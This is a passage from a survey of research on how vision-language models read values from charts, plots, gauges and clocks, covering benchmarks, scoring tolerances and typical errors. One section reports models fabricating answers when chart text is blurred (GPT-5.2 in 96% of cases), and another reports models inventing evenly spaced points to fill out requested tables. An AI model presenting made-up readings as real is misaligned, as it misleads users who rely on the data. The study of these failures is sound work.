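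Extra reasoning helped mainly when the model had to count and then calculate. o1 gave the correct average number of dots per colour 78% of the time, compared with 4% for GPT-4o. But o1 read the value of a single bar correctly only 34% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-4o. On BlindTest, the reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash (71.6%) did no better than the standard version (72.8%).

Larger models weren't reliably better. Mukherjee and Ren compared InternVL2 models with about 2, 8 and 26 billion parameters, and the larger ones did little or no better on many combinations of task and encoding. The two smaller models have vision encoders of the same size, while the largest model's is about 20 times as big. Phi-3.5 Vision, with only 4.2 billion parameters, read 64% of single bars correctly, far more than GPT-4o did.

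### Finding a small difference between two charts

Comparing two versions of a chart is harder than comparing two bars, because the model first has to find what changed. *Chartab* (Bansal, Soselia and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of charts that differ in one, two or three data values, and other pairs that differ in colours, text style or the position of the legend. A model gets up to 5 points for identifying which values changed and up to 5 for giving those values in both charts.

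The experiments tested GPT-4o and four families of open models. In the standard procedure, the model writes out the data table behind each chart and then compares the tables. All the models had more trouble with complex charts, such as radar charts and 3D bars, than with ordinary bars and lines. Qwen2.5-VL beat GPT-4o on most chart types when a single value had changed.

Bansal and colleagues also had Phi-3.5 compare the images directly, without writing out tables. Using tables raised its score from 2.6 to 4.7 out of 10 on ordinary bar charts and from 2.9 to 5.4 on line charts. The tables gave no advantage on 3D bars, radar charts, box plots or charts with several axes, where Phi-3.5 scored below 2 with either method.

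One possible explanation is that Phi-3.5 didn't match each mark with its counterpart in the other image. Errors cancel in a direct comparison only if the model does this. Without it, direct comparison loses its expected advantage over tables, where a single misread value creates a false difference. The scoring also favours tables, because half the points are for stating values. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can see that two bars differ.

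Unlike in EncQA, larger models did better on most of these tasks. One possible reason is that writing out and comparing whole tables requires following a long procedure and keeping to a format, as well as visual perception, and larger language models are usually better at those two skills.

### The smallest difference a model can detect

None of the studies reported here measures the smallest difference between two plotted values that a model can reliably detect. BlindTest comes closest because it varies gaps in steps of 5%, but it uses circles rather than plotted values. Mukherjee and Ren kept the difference between averages fixed at about 20 units. Bansal and colleagues changed values by random amounts but did not report scores by the size of the change, so a missed difference could have been tiny or obvious.

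The missing experiment would be simple to run. A program draws two unlabelled bars, one 200 pixels high and the other taller by 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels, and randomly puts the taller one on the left or right. The model has to pick the taller bar. With 300 pairs for each difference, the margin of error is about five percentage points. As the difference grows, accuracy should rise from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, towards 100%. Researchers usually take the difference at which accuracy reaches 75% as the threshold. The images have to be small enough that no model service shrinks them.

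Repeating the test with bars of 100 and 400 pixels would show whether the threshold grows with height, as Weber's law predicts. Other versions could put more bars between the two being compared, replace the bars with points on a line, or move the two bars into separate charts.

The same images, with a value axis added, could also show whether models compare marks directly. The researchers would ask for the height of each bar separately and calculate the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the errors. If a model compares bars by reading each one independently and subtracting, its 75% threshold should be about $0.95\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were equivalent to 8 pixels, the threshold would be about 7.6 pixels. A model that reliably spotted a 2-pixel difference despite such errors could not be subtracting two independent readings.

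## Experiments on reading single values from unlabelled charts and dials

Researchers have tested how accurately models state a single value much more thoroughly than how small a difference they can see. The most recent scores come from clocks. In September 2025, Alek Safar launched ClockBench, a test with 180 analogue clock faces. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the best of eleven models read the clocks correctly 13.3% of the time, against 89.1% for people, and that the best score a year later was 66.7%. In April 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gave a top score of about 50%, achieved by GPT-5.4 High according to *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026). Safar keeps the full set of clocks private (The Decoder, *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*), so the rise probably reflects better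 reading rather than memorised answers.

The three most detailed tests of chart and instrument reading used models from 2024 and 2025. Their scores are out of date, but the tests break the task down far enough to show which kinds of reading fail.

### One value from an unlabelled chart

*Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* introduced CRBench, a set of 2,453 questions that each ask for one value from an unlabelled chart. Plotting scripts produced the charts for 2,101 of the questions, so the correct values come straight from the data. The other 352 questions use published charts from sources such as Statista and Our World in Data. An answer counts as correct if it is within 2% of the reference value.

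| Reader | Synthetic bars | Synthetic lines | Synthetic radar | Synthetic area | Real lines | All charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90% | 94% | 84% | 57% | 65% | 78.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | 84% | 86% | 27% | 28% | 61% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 70% | 71% | 12% | 33% | 47% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 22% | 25% | 13% | 15% | 27% | 21.7% |

Qwen came within about seven points of people on synthetic bars and lines. Radar and area charts make up only 13% of the questions but account for nearly half of people's overall lead. A radar chart has an axis for each variable, all running outwards from the centre, and the reader has to judge a point's position against concentric circles. People read radar charts well but the models did not, and both did poorly on area charts.

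The scores on real charts are less reliable because annotators checked the reference values by estimating them from the charts. A reference value can therefore be slightly off, and a perfect reading may count as wrong. This might be one reason why people scored only 65% on real line charts.

A model's general ability was a poor guide to how well it read values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got three times as many answers right as GPT-4o. Five existing models built specifically for charts scored between 5% and 36%.

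Some wrong answers were close. The correct answer to a question about Canada's share of renewable energy in 2020 was 27. Qwen identified the right axes, year and line, but read the point as "just below 28%" and answered 28. This was off by less than 4%, but was marked wrong because only answers between about 26.5 and 27.5 count as correct.

### Several readings from one plot

Engineers often need more than one number from a plot. *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026) tested this with 450 plots in 15 families, such as stress–strain diagrams and pump curves. A program drew each plot from known parameters and calculated the exact answers from them. Ravishankara gave each answer its own tolerance, intended to match how precisely a person could read that plot.

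In January 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got between 78% and 80% of the individual values right, and GPT-4o got 62%. But nearly all the plots required at least two final answers, and models often got only some of them right. Gemini got every final answer right on 72.0% of plots, GPT-4.1 on 68.4%, Claude on 61.3% and GPT-4o on 32.4%.

Simple probability explains much of this drop. If a model gets each answer right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ answers on a plot right with probability $p^n$. GPT-4o got 57% of the final answers right, so it should get every answer right on about 32% of plots with two answers and 19% of plots with three. Gemini got 83% right, which predicts 69% and 57%. It did slightly better than that because its errors were concentrated in a few families of plots.

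The table shows the share of final answers that each model got right in seven of the families.

| Plot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage and current of a resistor | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pump curve | 97% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Metal fatigue curve (both axes logarithmic) | 95% | 97% | 100% | 55% |
| Gain of a circuit (logarithmic frequency axis) | 87% | 90% | 72% | 67% |
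| Phase of a circuit (logarithmic frequency axis) | 62% | 60% | 37% | 28% |
| Frequency spectrum | 47% | 45% | 50% | 25% |
| Band-pass filter (logarithmic frequency axis) | 23% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

A band-pass filter lets through a range of frequencies and weakens the rest, so its plot looks like a hill. The models had to give the resonance frequency, where the hill peaks, and the bandwidth. To find the bandwidth, a reader locates the two frequencies $f_1$ and $f_2$ at which the curve is 3 decibels below its peak, and subtracts:

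$$B = f_2 - f_1$$

If the errors in the two frequencies are independent and each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the error in the bandwidth has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The relative error is usually much larger for the bandwidth than for the frequencies, because the bandwidth is usually much smaller. For example, if a filter's band runs from 951 to 1,051 Hz, an error of 1% in each frequency is about 10 Hz, and the resulting error of about 14 Hz is 14% of the bandwidth.

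The logarithmic axis makes this worse. If each factor of ten takes up 175 pixels, the band is less than 8 pixels wide. Misplacing one edge by a pixel then changes the bandwidth by about 13%.

Compounded errors can't be the only problem, though. No model got all the final answers right on any of the 30 band-pass plots. Gemini's 23% is its average accuracy on resonance frequency and bandwidth, so it found the resonance frequency on at most 46% of the plots, even if it got every bandwidth wrong. Finding that frequency takes only one reading, the position of the peak.

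Calculating an answer from two readings isn't always hard either. On every resistor plot, all four models got the resistance right, which requires dividing a voltage by a current. The plot is a straight line, so a reader can pick a convenient point, such as one where the line crosses the grid. A reader can't choose where the edges of a filter's band are, and they may fall between gridlines.

This may also explain why logarithmic axes caused trouble on some plots and not on others. The fatigue curves show how much stress a metal withstands for a given number of load cycles, and one question asks for the stress at 100,000 cycles. A logarithmic axis normally has a labelled tick there because 100,000 is a power of ten. The band-pass and phase questions instead ask for frequencies that can lie anywhere between ticks.

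Neither explanation accounts for the errors on frequency spectra, which show how strong each frequency in a signal is. The questions ask only for the positions of the two strongest peaks, on an axis that isn't logarithmic, yet no model got more than half of the answers right. Models may usually have found the strongest peak and missed the weaker one.

Ravishankara also scored intermediate readings, such as the height of a peak, to find out where errors begin. GPT-4o did better on these (68%) than on the final answers (57%), so it probably had trouble combining its readings. Gemini did better on the final answers (83%) than on the intermediate readings (77%). The comparison is only rough, because the intermediate and final readings may differ in difficulty.

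### Gauges, rulers and meters

Reading a gauge or a ruler is much like reading a chart, because the reader has to match a pointer or an edge to a scale. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on this task with MeasureBench, a set of 1,272 photographs of 26 types of instrument and 1,170 synthetic images. For each photograph, one annotator recorded a range of acceptable readings, such as 62 to 66 psi on a pressure gauge, and a second checked it.

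Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the 18 models, reading 30.2% of the photographs and 26.3% of the synthetic images correctly. On the photographs, Qwen3-VL-235B got 22.6%, GPT-5 19.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 14.3%. Gemini named the correct unit on 96.2% of the photographs, and thirteen of the models did so more than 90% of the time, so their errors were mostly in reading the value.

Gemini read 80.2% of digital displays correctly, where it only had to copy the digits. It read 31.5% of dials correctly and 21.9% of linear scales, such as rulers and measuring cylinders. It read only 3.8% of instruments that combine several kinds of display, such as water meters with a counter and several small dials.

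The models could usually explain how to read the instrument. One electricity meter in the test has five dials whose neighbouring pointers turn in opposite directions, and the reader has to take the lower number when a pointer is between two. Three models described this procedure correctly and then misread almost every pointer. When Lin and colleagues added step-by-step reading instructions to the prompt, Gemini's score on the photographs rose by only 1.6 points, GPT-5's by 0.1 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's not at all.

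Many errors were small. On an ammeter with a scale from 0 to 5, one model placed the needle one small tick too low and answered 4.4 instead of 4.5. Models also miscounted the ticks between two numbers. Sometimes two mistakes cancelled out. Gemini, for example, misjudged the divisions on a measuring cylinder, then made a second error that led it to the right volume. Scores that count only the final answer therefore slightly overstate how well models read.

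When Niu and colleagues relabelled their bar charts so that the ticks were 10 or 20 units apart, accuracy dropped sharply. But in MeasureBench, dials with one needle and few ticks, such as speedometers, were among the easier instruments to read. Models have fewer ticks to miscount on such dials, and annotators may also have accepted a wider range of readings on a coarse scale.

The blog post *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* suggests another cause. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip reached the labels, but did much worse when it stopped short and they had to extend the line. This is why the hour hand of a clock is harder to read than the minute hand. Bars and points on a chart are often far from the value axis, so they could cause the same difficulty, but the post doesn't test this.

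### Whether reasoning or a larger model helps

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer. This helps a great deal in mathematics but did little for reading values. The table compares scores with and without written reasoning on CRBench and on an older leaderboard from ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*.

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
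| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.3% | 60.7% |
| Charts | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.7% | 56.6% |
| Charts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 55.8% |
| Charts | GPT-4o | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| Clocks | Qwen3-VL-235B | 39.4% | 14.4% |
| Clocks | GPT-5 (Chat and High versions) | 32.8% | 11.1% |

The large drops on clocks come from comparing separate versions of each model, which may differ in other ways. On MeasureBench, Lin and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in six models, allowing up to 10,240 reasoning tokens. Reasoning improved accuracy very little and sometimes lowered it.

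The reasoning about the ammeter suggests why. The model tried 4.4, 4.6 and 4.45 before settling on 4.4. Each number was a new guess at the needle's position, and the model measured nothing between guesses. Reasoning can correct an arithmetic mistake or help a model use the right scale, but it doesn't make a rough estimate of the needle's position more precise.

Reasoning helps more when a question also involves counting or calculation, as o1's results on averages showed in Mukherjee and Ren's tests. It no longer seems to hurt accuracy at reading clocks, since the leading model in April 2026 was GPT-5.4 at a high reasoning setting.

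The evidence on whether larger models read values more accurately is mixed. The 7-, 32- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL have vision encoders of the same size, so they differ mainly in the language part. They scored 14.6%, 11.7% and 14.5% on MeasureBench's photographs, so making the language part about ten times as large made almost no difference. GPT-5 did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which scored 22.0%.

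The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did worse than the 7-billion one on both MeasureBench and CRBench. In the newer Qwen3-VL family, the 235-billion-parameter model read 22.6% of the photographs correctly, compared with 15.3% for the 8-billion one. A larger language part can help, but it does little to make up for inaccurate perception of the pointer.

### Answers drawn from expectation

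A model that can't read a value may give one that is common in its training data. The clearest example is 10:10, the time advertisers usually set clocks and watches to because it looks attractive. Photographs of clocks therefore show it far more often than other times. Lin and colleagues left photographs of clocks set to 10:10 out of MeasureBench, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B still answered "10:10" for 73% of the real clocks and 51% of the synthetic ones. GPT-5 gave that answer for 20% of the real clocks and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it for 24%, which fell to 3% after further training on clocks with evenly distributed times.

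On MeasureBench, answers from the Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 models cluster at multiples of ten, with or without reasoning, even though the correct readings are spread fairly smoothly between 0 and 100.

A probability calculation shows how this can happen even when a model sees the scale reasonably well. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a value $v$ depends both on how well it fits the image and on how common it was beforehand:

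$$P(v \mid \text{image}) \propto P(\text{image} \mid v)\,P(v)$$

Suppose the image narrows a reading down to 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42, all of which fit equally well, and 40 is five times as common in the training data as each of the others. Then 40 has a probability of 5/9, or 56%, and the others have 11% each. A model that always gives its most probable answer will say 40 every time, even though the five values are equally likely on this instrument. A sharper view of the needle would rule out the wrong values and leave less room for expectation. (Language models don't necessarily calculate this way, but training on text and images rewards similar behaviour.)

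Such guesses are most misleading when a value is unusual, which is often why someone is checking the chart in the first place.

Newer models still fill gaps in this way, but some do it much more often than others. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred single elements of charts from scientific papers so that nobody could work out the missing text. When they blurred the label "Academic Funding" in one chart and asked about it, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. GPT-5.2 made up an answer in 96% of such cases, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%.

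When nothing was missing, the two models did almost equally well. On 1,000 questions that involved counting, calculating, comparing and recognising patterns, Gemini got 81.0% right and GPT-5.2 got 78.4%. A good score on clear charts is therefore weak evidence of whether a model will warn the user when it can't read something. Gemini's relative honesty here may not carry over to other images, since Vohra and Xu found that Gemini models often gave confident wrong answers about small objects in photos.

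### Models from 2026

None of the studies reported here ran the newest models on CRBench, PlotChain or MeasureBench, so the evidence on current models comes from similar tests. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 Instant and two Gemini 3 models on videos of circular, linear and Vernier gauges whose readings changed at different speeds. The tests took place in the first months of 2026, and the paper concluded that none of the models was reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring. Following a moving needle is harder than reading a still one, so this result doesn't directly apply to charts.

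*Do you "see" what I "see"?* (Evans, Naiman and colleagues, October 2026) tested smaller models from the GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.5 families on 200 synthetic scientific figures, about 41% of which had several panels. The models counted the bars of a histogram well when there were few, but undercounted as the number grew. When they estimated the mean of the data in a panel, Gemini was the closest among the cheaper models, and higher reasoning settings or larger models generally gave better estimates.

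More panels made some tasks harder. GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku became worse at identifying the type of plot in a panel, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini stayed about as accurate. Most models misread the labels on vertical axes more often than those on horizontal axes, probably because the text is rotated. GPT-5.4 mini with high reasoning gave the best results overall and cost about $55 for all the questions, while GPT-5.4 nano at its default setting gave the worst and cost less than $1.

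Tests of the latest models often let them use tools. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) with 64% on 161 tasks about scientific images. It could run code and inspect parts of each image, so its score doesn't measure how well it reads a scale unaided.

Research on drawing clocks tests recent models more directly. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) describes a system that generates pictures of clocks showing a requested time. The researchers checked the time shown in each picture with GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and a small neural network built only for reading clocks. A reading matched the request if both hands were within 6 degrees of the right position, which is one minute for the minute hand.

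| Reader | Quarter hours | Times between the five-minute marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| Specialised clock reader | 77.7% | 77.6% |

Some of the clocks were drawn wrongly, so these scores don't measure reading alone. But the specialised reader found the same share of matches at quarter hours as at other times, so the drawings were probably about equally accurate for both. If so, the drops of 21 points for GPT-5.6 and 16 for Claude Opus 5 must come mostly from misreading. If the specialised reader was right about which clocks matched, GPT-5.6 confirmed roughly 92% of them at quarter hours and only 65% at other times.

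At a quarter hour, the minute hand points at 12, 3, 6 or 9. At the other times, it lies between two numerals and the reader has to interpolate. This could explain the drop, but so could a preference for familiar times, and the test can't separate the two causes. The specialised reader worked from images of only 224 by 224 pixels, so low resolution isn't the cause. The prompt told the two general models to reply with only the time, and they might have done better with more room to reason.

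## Extracting whole data tables, and what the scoring tolerance conceals

Someone who reuses published data, for example to pool the results of several trials, usually needs every value in a chart. Models now readily write out these values as a table, but their published scores range from under 20% to 96%. Some tests use much harder charts than others, and the tests also have different rules for deciding when a number is right.

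### Different scores for the same readings

Most tests count a reading $\hat{v}$ of a true value $v$ as correct if its relative error is within a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\frac{|\hat{v} - v|}{|v|} \le \tau$$

The score is the share of readings that fall within a set tolerance of the true value. According to *ChartAgent* (2025), the standard tolerance for questions about charts is 5%. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* uses 2% because people's estimates consistently fell within that margin.

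Another approach is to average the errors instead of counting passes. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of $n$ readings is

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n}\left(\frac{|\hat{v}_1 - v_1|}{|v_1|} + \dots + \frac{|\hat{v}_n - v_n|}{|v_n|}\right)$$

Small values can dominate this average. If a model reads 0.1 instead of 0.001 on an axis from 0 to 100, nobody could see the difference, but the relative error is 9,900%. For this reason He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, divide every error by the chart's largest absolute value, $V_{\max}$:

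$$\text{Adaptive MAPE} = \frac{100\%}{n\,V_{\max}}\Big(|\hat{v}_1 - v_1| + \dots + |\hat{v}_n - v_n|\Big)$$

Suppose a chart has four bars and a model reads each of them one unit too high, perhaps because it misplaced the axis.

| True value | Reading | Relative error | Error divided by the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 81 | 1.25% | 1.25% |
| 40 | 41 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 8 | 9 | 12.5% | 1.25% |
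| 2 | 3 | 50% | 1.25% |
| Average | | 16.6% (MAPE) | 1.25% (Adaptive MAPE) |

The model gets two of the four values right with a 5% tolerance, one with 2%, and none with 1%. An Adaptive MAPE of 1.25% is a fair description if the goal is to redraw the chart, because the new bars would look the same as the old ones. But it is misleading for anyone who cares about the smallest bar, which the model read as 50% larger than it is.

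Relative tolerance becomes too lenient when an axis starts far from zero. On an axis from 95 to 105, answering "100" every time would pass at 5% tolerance for any true value above 95.3. Adaptive MAPE has the same weakness because it divides by the largest value rather than the axis range. Years are an extreme case, since 5% of 2015 is about 100 years. ChartQAPro, a harder successor to ChartQA, therefore requires an exact match for years, as *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026) explains.

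A test of whole tables also has to decide which reading to compare with which true value. An early score, Relative Number Set Similarity (RNSS), ignores the labels and pairs up the numbers in whatever way makes the total error smallest. A model that swaps two columns can still get full marks. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *DePlot*, replaced it with Relative Mapping Similarity (RMS), which pairs entries by their row and column labels. Each pair earns

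$$s = (1 - \text{label difference}) \times (1 - \text{relative error})$$

The precision $P$ is the total divided by the number of entries in the extracted table, and the recall $R$ is the total divided by the number in the true table. Invented entries lower the precision, and missing ones lower the recall. The final score is $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Six people rated 50 extracted tables, and their ratings correlated at 0.87 with RMS and 0.46 with RNSS.

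### Correct structure, imprecise values

He and colleagues began with two small pilot experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. In the first, they asked it for the data behind 200 bar, line and pie charts from ChartQA. The table had the right rows and columns for 194 of them (97%). Of the other six tables, four had extra rows or columns, and in two the model had misinterpreted the rows or columns.

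In the second pilot, He and colleagues drew 50 charts twice, once with the values printed and once without. They asked the model for the values one at a time, and then asked it to fill in a complete table whose numbers had been blanked out.

| Request | MAPE with printed values | MAPE without printed values |
|---|---|---|
| One value at a time | 1.8% | 7.4% |
| Whole table | 1.3% | 7.2% |

Since the data were identical, the extra five to six points of error came from measuring the values instead of copying them. Asking for the whole table at once did not reduce accuracy.

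The full benchmark, ExChart-Bench, contains 3,600 charts (744 real, the rest synthetic) with 33,757 values in total. He and colleagues removed all printed values from the charts, editing the images of the real ones, and gave the models a table to fill in. The table below shows the Adaptive MAPE of five models from 2024 and 2025 (lower is better).

| Model | All values | Bar | Line | Scatter | Pie | Radar |
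|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 5.9% | 3.8% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 9.2% | 13.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 3.8% | 4.4% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.5% | 10.5% | 6.4% | 5.8% | 4.6% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 13.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 16.0% | 13.7% | 22.4% | 8.2% | 14.6% | 25.5% |

A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that He and colleagues trained for the task reached 4.9%. They don't consider any of the models, including their own, accurate enough to use without human checks.

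The ranking depends on how the errors are averaged. The overall figures weight every value equally, so pie and radar charts, which contain few values each, count for little. If all five chart types counted equally, GPT-4.1 would come first with an average error of 7.2%, followed by GLM-4.5V at 7.3%, and Gemini would fall well behind at 10.1%.

If a model returned a table of the wrong shape, every value in it counted as 100% wrong, so some of these errors have nothing to do with reading values. Qwen2.5-VL-7B returned such tables for about 10% of charts, which probably accounts for around half of its error.

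This rule matters even more when the model has to work out how many values there are. *ChartRevive* (Ueno and Pandey, 2026) applied Adaptive MAPE with the same penalty to 3,250 synthetic charts, but gave the models no table to fill in. On scatter plots, its five models had errors of 47.4% to 99.6%, even though they included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are much newer than the models in ExChart-Bench. Missing a single point in a scatter plot made the whole table count as wrong. The ExChart pilot avoided this problem because it contained no scatter plots.

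He and colleagues also describe typical mistakes. Models often smoothed out sudden spikes in line charts or repeated the previous value. They overestimated small values near the centre of radar charts and miscounted the digits of values above 100,000. When a bar had a height of zero, they frequently got that value and the following ones wrong.

### Accuracy falls along the output

When a model extracts a table, the values it writes later tend to be less accurate. He and colleagues found this by dividing each output into quarters, although the total size of the table made little difference. They suspect that models rely partly on the values they have already written, so errors build up. Alternatively, the last values in a table may be harder to read.

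*Losing Sight of the Image in Long Chart Extraction* (Goel, Das and Takahashi, 2026) used scatter plots to separate these explanations. The study tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, on 175 charts from biomedical papers and 300 synthetic ones. An extracted point counted as correct if its distance from a real marker was within 2% of the axis ranges. On the scatter plots from papers, GPT-5.6 Luna's precision fell from 61.4% in the first quarter of the output to 49.1% in the last, and Qwen3.8 Flash's fell from 50.3% to 27.9%.

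The models wrote the points from left to right, so the later points might have been less accurate because the right side of a chart is harder to read. To test this, Goel and colleagues mirrored 100 synthetic single-series charts, which moved points from the end of the output to the start. The same points were 6 to 24 percentage points less likely to be correct when the models wrote them late. Mirroring also moves each point to the other side of the image, but a second test changed only the writing order. When GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the points of real charts from right to left, its precision rose from 48.5% to 51.7% on the right and fell from 60.9% to 58.2% on the left. Writing order therefore affects precision by itself, but in this test it explains only part of the gap between the two sides.

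In some outputs, the model also stopped following the image partway through and wrote regular grids, evenly spaced sequences or copies of earlier points. This happened in 10% of GPT-5.6 Luna's outputs for real scatter plots and 71% of Qwen3.8 Flash's. Asking for a complete table made the problem worse. Across 60 synthetic charts with a deliberately empty area, GPT-5.6 Luna placed 9 points in that area under the normal prompt and 651 when the prompt also stated the minimum number of points the table had to contain.

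The resulting tables look normal, and a program that checks only their format would accept them. He and colleagues interviewed five practitioners who had run into this problem. They worked in finance, science and social science, and each had extracted data from charts more than ten times. All mainly used interactive tools, which they found slow but trustworthy because they could see each marked point on the chart. Four had also asked models such as GPT-4 or Gemini for tables or code. One complained that the model often repeated a value in several consecutive cells. Missing data were easy to see, but checking whether the numbers were accurate meant measuring them again. A financial analyst worried that a small error could lead to a bad investment, and a graduate student pointed out that reviewers would question results from an unreliable method.

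### How the tolerance changes the ranking

PlotPick is an open-source program that uses vision-language models to extract numbers from scientific figures. In *PlotPick*, its developer Carstensen (2026) compared six general-purpose vision-language models from 2025 and 2026 with DePlot, the small model that Liu and colleagues built solely to turn charts into tables. One set of tests used 529 computer-drawn charts from PlotQA, a public collection of charts and questions. The score is again an $F_1$, but each number counts as either matched or unmatched, depending on whether it falls within the tolerance.

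| Model | 10% tolerance | 5% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 89.0% | 83.0% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.1% | 89.2% | 86.0% | 82.8% |
| DePlot | 87.7% | 87.0% | 85.1% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.7% | 83.2% | 79.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 74.0% | 64.9% | 53.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 64.6% | 56.7% | 42.9% | 31.7% |

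At a 10% tolerance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads DePlot by more than four points, but at 1% it is eight points behind. GPT-5.4 mini's score falls 24 points from the 10% tolerance to the 1% tolerance, so roughly three in ten of the values it read to within 10% were more than 1% off. DePlot's score falls only five points. Among the values that each model read to within 5%, DePlot's median error was 0.05%, compared with 0.12% to 0.98% for the others.

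DePlot had an advantage, however, because Liu and colleagues trained it on other charts from PlotQA, drawn by the same program. Carstensen notes that some of the numbers behind the test charts may also have appeared in training. DePlot received the original images, whereas the other models got versions at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side, which could matter at a 1% tolerance. Even so, on the 103 charts with typical values of at least a million, DePlot trailed Gemini 3 Flash by 11 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 19 at a 5% tolerance.

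On 300 charts from another collection, ChartX, DePlot scored 74.3% at 5% tolerance, and nine general-purpose models scored 79.1% to 96.0%. Much of the gap came from box plots, where DePlot gave one number per box instead of the quartiles and extremes. Tightening the tolerance to 1% lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by less than two points, to 94.3%. But a third of these charts print their values, and the score also gives credit for numbers in labels, so this result is weaker evidence of how precisely the model measures values from the graphics than the PlotQA result.

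The PlotQA scoring is also lenient because the reference data contain only one series per chart, and Carstensen graded whichever row or column of the model's table fitted best. A model that read every value correctly but assigned the values to the wrong series would still score 100%. The sample is mostly horizontal bar charts (427 of 529). Carstensen chose the main tolerance of 5% after seeing results, and tested only one of the models that PlotPick offers, Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither the program as a whole nor its accuracy on real biomedical figures has been tested.

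An earlier version of the paper reached a different conclusion because of a scoring mistake. On those 427 bar charts, the scoring program compared the models' answers with the category labels instead of the lengths of the bars. The labels were years, so the reported scores of 86% to 99% mostly measured whether a table contained a column of years. The tolerance would have helped hide the mistake, because any two years within a century of each other match at 5%. That version also compared these scores with DePlot's published 94.2%, which Liu and colleagues had calculated with RMS on the full PlotQA test set. Carstensen has withdrawn the claim that every general-purpose model beat DePlot on both collections.

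Tolerance has an even larger effect on scatter plots. On Goel and colleagues' synthetic plots, GPT-5.6 Luna's precision was 55.6% when the allowed distance between an extracted point and a marker was 1% of the axis ranges, 83.7% at 2% and 98.7% at 5%. Precision on real scatter plots was lower, at 27.2%, 55.2% and 88.8%, partly because annotators had marked only some of the points in dense charts.

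A high score at 5% can also be luck. A circle with a radius of 5% of the axis ranges covers about 0.8% of the plot. If 300 markers are scattered at random, a point placed blindly has about a 90% chance of landing within that distance of at least one. The chance is about 31% at 2% and about 9% at 1%. So in a dense scatter plot, only the strict tolerances show whether a model has read the points.

Some newer tests report more than one tolerance. *PlotGround* (2026) uses 5% and 2% for questions about figures from scientific papers, and *ChartArena* (2026) scores extracted tables at strict, slight and high tolerance levels.

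### How small errors can change a trial's result

Carstensen gives an example of what a 5% tolerance can mean in medical research. Suppose a chart shows average scores of 20.0 and 22.0 for the two groups in a trial, with a standard deviation of 5. Researchers who combine several trials often convert such results into a standardised effect size, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation:

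$$d = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{s} = \frac{22.0 - 20.0}{5} = 0.40$$

If a model reads 21.0 and 20.9, the effect size becomes −0.02, and the treatment seems to do nothing. If it reads 19.0 and 23.1, the effect size becomes 0.82, about twice the true one. All four readings are within 5% of the true values, so a test with a 5% tolerance would count them as correct.

These are the worst cases, where the two errors go in opposite directions instead of cancelling. In general, with a tolerance of $\tau$, the relative error of the difference can be as large as

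$$\tau \cdot \frac{m_1 + m_2}{|m_2 - m_1|}$$

In this example the second factor is 21, so a 5% error in each average can produce an error of up to 105% in their difference. A tolerance of 1% would keep the effect size between 0.32 and 0.48.

### Scoring values and times separately

RMS pairs entries by their labels, so it can give a low score to an extraction whose values are correct. GPT-5.2 extracted an epidemic curve correctly except for a one-day shift, and scored only 46.5%. An exact extraction by Gemini scored 4.2% because its column headings differed from those in the reference table.

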